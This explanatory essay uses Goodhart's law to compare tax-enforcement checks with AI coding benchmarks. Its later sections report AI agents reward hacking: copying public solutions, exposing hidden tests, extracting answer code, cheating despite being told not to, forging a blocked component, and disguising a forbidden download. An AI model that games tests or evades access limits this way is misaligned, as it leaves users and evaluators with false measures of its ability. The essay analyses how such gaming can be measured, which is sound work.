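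The episode is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If listing children hadn't saved anyone tax, the number on tax returns would probably have been a decent count of the children taxpayers supported.

### From the racecourse to the tax form

Congress wanted to lower taxes for people who supported a child or another relative. The IRS couldn't observe that support, so in practice the tax depended on the names that filers wrote on the form. A filer could list more names without supporting anybody, much as the boat could collect points without racing. Requiring Social Security numbers made false names harder to use but didn't change the definition of a dependent, so the fall in the count could be evidence about whether the old claims were true.

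The method is to add a check, change as little else as possible, and treat the fall in the measure as the part that people had gamed:

gamed share = (count before − count after − fall expected anyway) ÷ count before

The popular version of the story assumes that the number of dependents would otherwise have stayed the same, so seven million missing out of 77 million gives a gamed share of about 9 percent. LaLumia and Sallee's estimate of 4.2 million already excludes the losses they would expect in an ordinary year, and dividing it by 77 million gives 5.5 percent. If the count would otherwise have grown, the gamed share is larger than the raw drop suggests.

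### Honest claims disappear too

The formula overestimates when the check also deters honest people. The best evidence on this comes from the opposite kind of change, in which the US loosened a reporting rule. Before 1985, anyone who deducted a noncash gift to charity, such as old clothes, had to attach a statement describing it. From 1985, only people who reported more than $500 of such gifts had to describe them, on a separate form. Reported gifts rose, and Tazhitdinova (2017), in *Reducing Evasion Through Self-Reporting*, worked out how much of the increase was false.

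Some people whose gifts came to slightly more than $500 reported exactly $500 to avoid the form. She inferred from the resulting shortage of claims just above the threshold that people would give up $82 on average, in 2015 dollars, to avoid the paperwork. She used that figure to estimate how many honest donors the old statement had discouraged, and attributed the rest of the increase to evasion, concluding that at least 48 percent of the new donations were untruthful.

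That means up to about half were honest. If Congress had introduced the paperwork instead of relaxing it, those honest donors would presumably have dropped out, and the formula would have counted them as cheats, so the estimated share of gaming could have been twice the true share.

The error for dependents was probably smaller. The $82 is worth about $40 in 1987 money, while claiming a dependent saved a filer in the 15 percent bracket $285. Getting a child's number took more effort than filling in a form, but most parents still had a good reason to do it.

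The formula can also produce an underestimate, because false claims that pass the check, such as those using a borrowed number, stay in the count.

### Child care and charity

Claims for the child care credit dropped similarly two years after the change for dependents, when parents first had to identify whoever looked after their children. They fell from 8.7 million for 1988 to 6 million for 1989, according to a Washington Post story in the Roanoke Times (1991). If gaming explained the entire drop, 31 percent of the 1988 claims were gamed.

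Some of the 2.7 million taxpayers who stopped claiming the child care credit may still have been paying for care. Time magazine thought it unlikely that so many had stopped paying in a single year, and an IRS spokesman suggested that some parents had given up the credit to keep a carer who didn't report the income. In those families the child and the expense were real, and the carer was the one cheating. The number of child care providers in the IRS's figures rose from 262,000 to 431,000 at the same time, so the check seems to have exposed a good deal of cheating by carers.

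Congress had also lowered the age limit for the credit from 15 to 13 and stopped parents from combining it with a tax-free child care account from an employer. Both changes would have reduced honest claims, so the formula should include them in the expected fall. The 31 percent leaves them out for lack of an estimate, so it is probably too high by an unknown amount.

France has a better-measured case. Until 1983, French taxpayers could deduct gifts to charity without submitting receipts, though they had to keep them in case of an audit. Then the government required them to attach the receipts to their returns. Reported gifts fell by more than 75 percent the following year, and more than 25 years later they were still below half their old level.

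Fack and Landais (2015), in *The Effect of Tax Enforcement on Tax Elasticities*, used outside records of donations to check whether people had stopped giving. They concluded that the fall came from changes in reporting rather than giving. Their preferred estimate is that about 60 percent of the amount reported before the reform was false, and their most conservative estimate is close to 40 percent. Since reported donations fell by 75 percent, those estimates leave between a fifth and almost half of the drop to other causes, presumably in large part donors who gave but didn't bother to claim it.

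### Sealing off the answers to a coding test

AI evaluators have run the same kind of before-and-after comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks taken from real software projects. An AI agent, a model that can run commands and use tools, has to write a fix, which hidden tests then grade. But the projects' programmers had already solved these problems and their solutions are public, so an agent with internet access can look them up and copy them.

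In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, published an audit of this behaviour. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 without seeing which had passed. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved a known fix in 63 percent of the successful attempts. Across all attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57 percent and in the project's stored history in 9 percent.

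Cursor then removed the stored history and blocked internet access, except for downloads of standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, the largest drop in the study, so the company is very unlikely to have designed the test to make its own model look good.

For Opus 4.8, the formula gives a gamed share of 16 percent, far below the 63 percent in the audit. The error runs in the opposite direction from the tax cases:

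| Case | Before the check | After | Raw fall | Better estimate of the gamed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US dependents | 77 million | 70 million | 9% | 5.5% |
| US child care credit | 8.7 million | 6 million | 31% | None |
| French charitable gifts | 100 (index) | Under 25 | Over 75% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 16% | 63% |

The difference arises because an AI agent that copies an answer may also be able to work it out. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of the 731 tasks with open access, roughly 400 of them by copying. It lost only about 103 passes when Cursor closed the loophole. If it still passed every task it had originally solved without copying, it also solved about three quarters of the tasks it had previously copied.

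*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a leading model copied the official solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, or 68 percent.

Taxpayers had no such fallback, because somebody who had claimed a nonexistent child for 1986 had no real one to claim instead for 1987. Apart from the false claims that continued, the fall in dependents therefore measures both how many claims were false and how many depended on the loophole. For an AI model those are separate quantities. The 73.0 percent is the relevant figure for a buyer who wants to know how well the model codes, and the 63 percent for somebody worried about its willingness to take forbidden shortcuts.

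The other errors in the formula also affect comparisons of AI scores. Blocking the internet may have prevented Opus 4.8 from passing some tasks honestly, because programmers have good reasons to look things up. The block also doesn't stop a model from using solutions it memorised during training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

Other changes can hide the effect altogether. Around the time they restricted access, Dan and colleagues also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, often because the old tests would have rejected correct work. Some of these repairs raised scores. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the tasks in the new version without internet access, but we would learn little about copying by comparing that score with one from the old version.

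### What to do with the attempts that cheated

An evaluator who can't close a loophole may still be able to find the attempts that used it. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) looked for such attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited its intermediate submissions on some tasks to reveal the hidden tests, and had extracted source code containing the expected answer on another.

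The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which assumes the model would have failed without cheating. The coding results suggest this assumption is often wrong. Excluding those attempts avoids the assumption, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

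I would not apply the three-quarters figure from SWE-bench Pro here. Rogero reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, so the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated could well have been those it was least able to solve. Only a rerun with the loopholes closed would show how many it could complete without cheating.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The boat broke no rule of its race, so in that respect it is closer to legal tax avoidance than to claiming an invented child, which was illegal. A better match from the same period is the double exemption for working teenagers, which was legal until the 1986 Act ended it.

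Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) study this kind of legal loophole in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They argue that regulations resemble the reward functions used to train AI, because both define measurable outcomes but only partly specify their purpose. In 32 simulations of real regulations with later fixes removed, a model trained to raise its score rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes those fixes had closed.

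Whether the exploit was legal makes little difference to measurement, though. An invented child and a legal double exemption would both make the number of exemptions a less accurate count of people. NIST, the US government's standards agency, similarly judges solutions to AI tests by whether they violate the evaluator's intent, even if they break no explicit rule.

Current models also break explicit rules. Rogero reproduces results from METR's 2025 tests, in which the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent both under the original instructions and after METR added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95 percent when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. Inventing dependents is more like this behaviour than like the boat's.

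Mistakes are harder to fit into the analogy, because the filers who made them weren't trying to game anything. But the boat wasn't trying to deceive anybody either. As Rogero explains, simple systems found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training reinforced it. Tax mistakes can be reinforced in a similar way. A filer who forgets an eligible child has a reason to find the error, while one who wrongly claims a nephew gets a smaller bill and may repeat the claim every year.

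This reply works only for mistakes that the tax saving helped to preserve. Others would have happened even if claiming a dependent had saved no tax, and Goodhart's law doesn't apply to them. "Gamed share" is therefore a slightly unfair name, because the formula counts every claim that the check removed, whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

The analogy fails most clearly on how exploits spread. Millions of taxpayers decided separately whether to cheat, and most didn't. Training involves no such separate decisions. When an exploit raises the score, training can strengthen it throughout a model, and every copy of that model then has the same tendency. Rogero gives a harmless example from OpenAI, which had trained a scoring model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The scoring model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI used some of the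 resulting answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

People also respond to rewards. In France, Fack and Landais estimate that a 1 percent fall in the after-tax cost of giving raised false claims by more than 2 percent. Erroneous claims for US dependents also became much more common over the 14 years from 1965 to 1979. But AI behavior can change greatly from one model to the next. In Cursor's tests, closing the loopholes lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than one point and Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points.

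The trend isn't always upward. When Dan and colleagues left internet access open, only 5 percent of Claude Opus 5's attempts contacted a code-hosting site, though their tasks and setup differed from Cursor's. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. How often one model games its tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often the next one will, whereas American taxpayers' honesty probably didn't change much from one filing season to the next.

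Taxpayers and AI agents also reacted differently to being checked. The IRS checked few of the numbers, yet the missing dependents did not reappear on tax returns. AI agents often look for another way to cheat. After Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, some agents that could no longer download a software component forged one. The forgeries passed when the grader ran in the agent's own workspace and failed only when the team graded the code on a clean copy. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a forbidden download request as permitted traffic, but the system refused that too. A small fall in an AI model's score after one check may therefore mean that it had cheated little, could do the work honestly, or had found another loophole.
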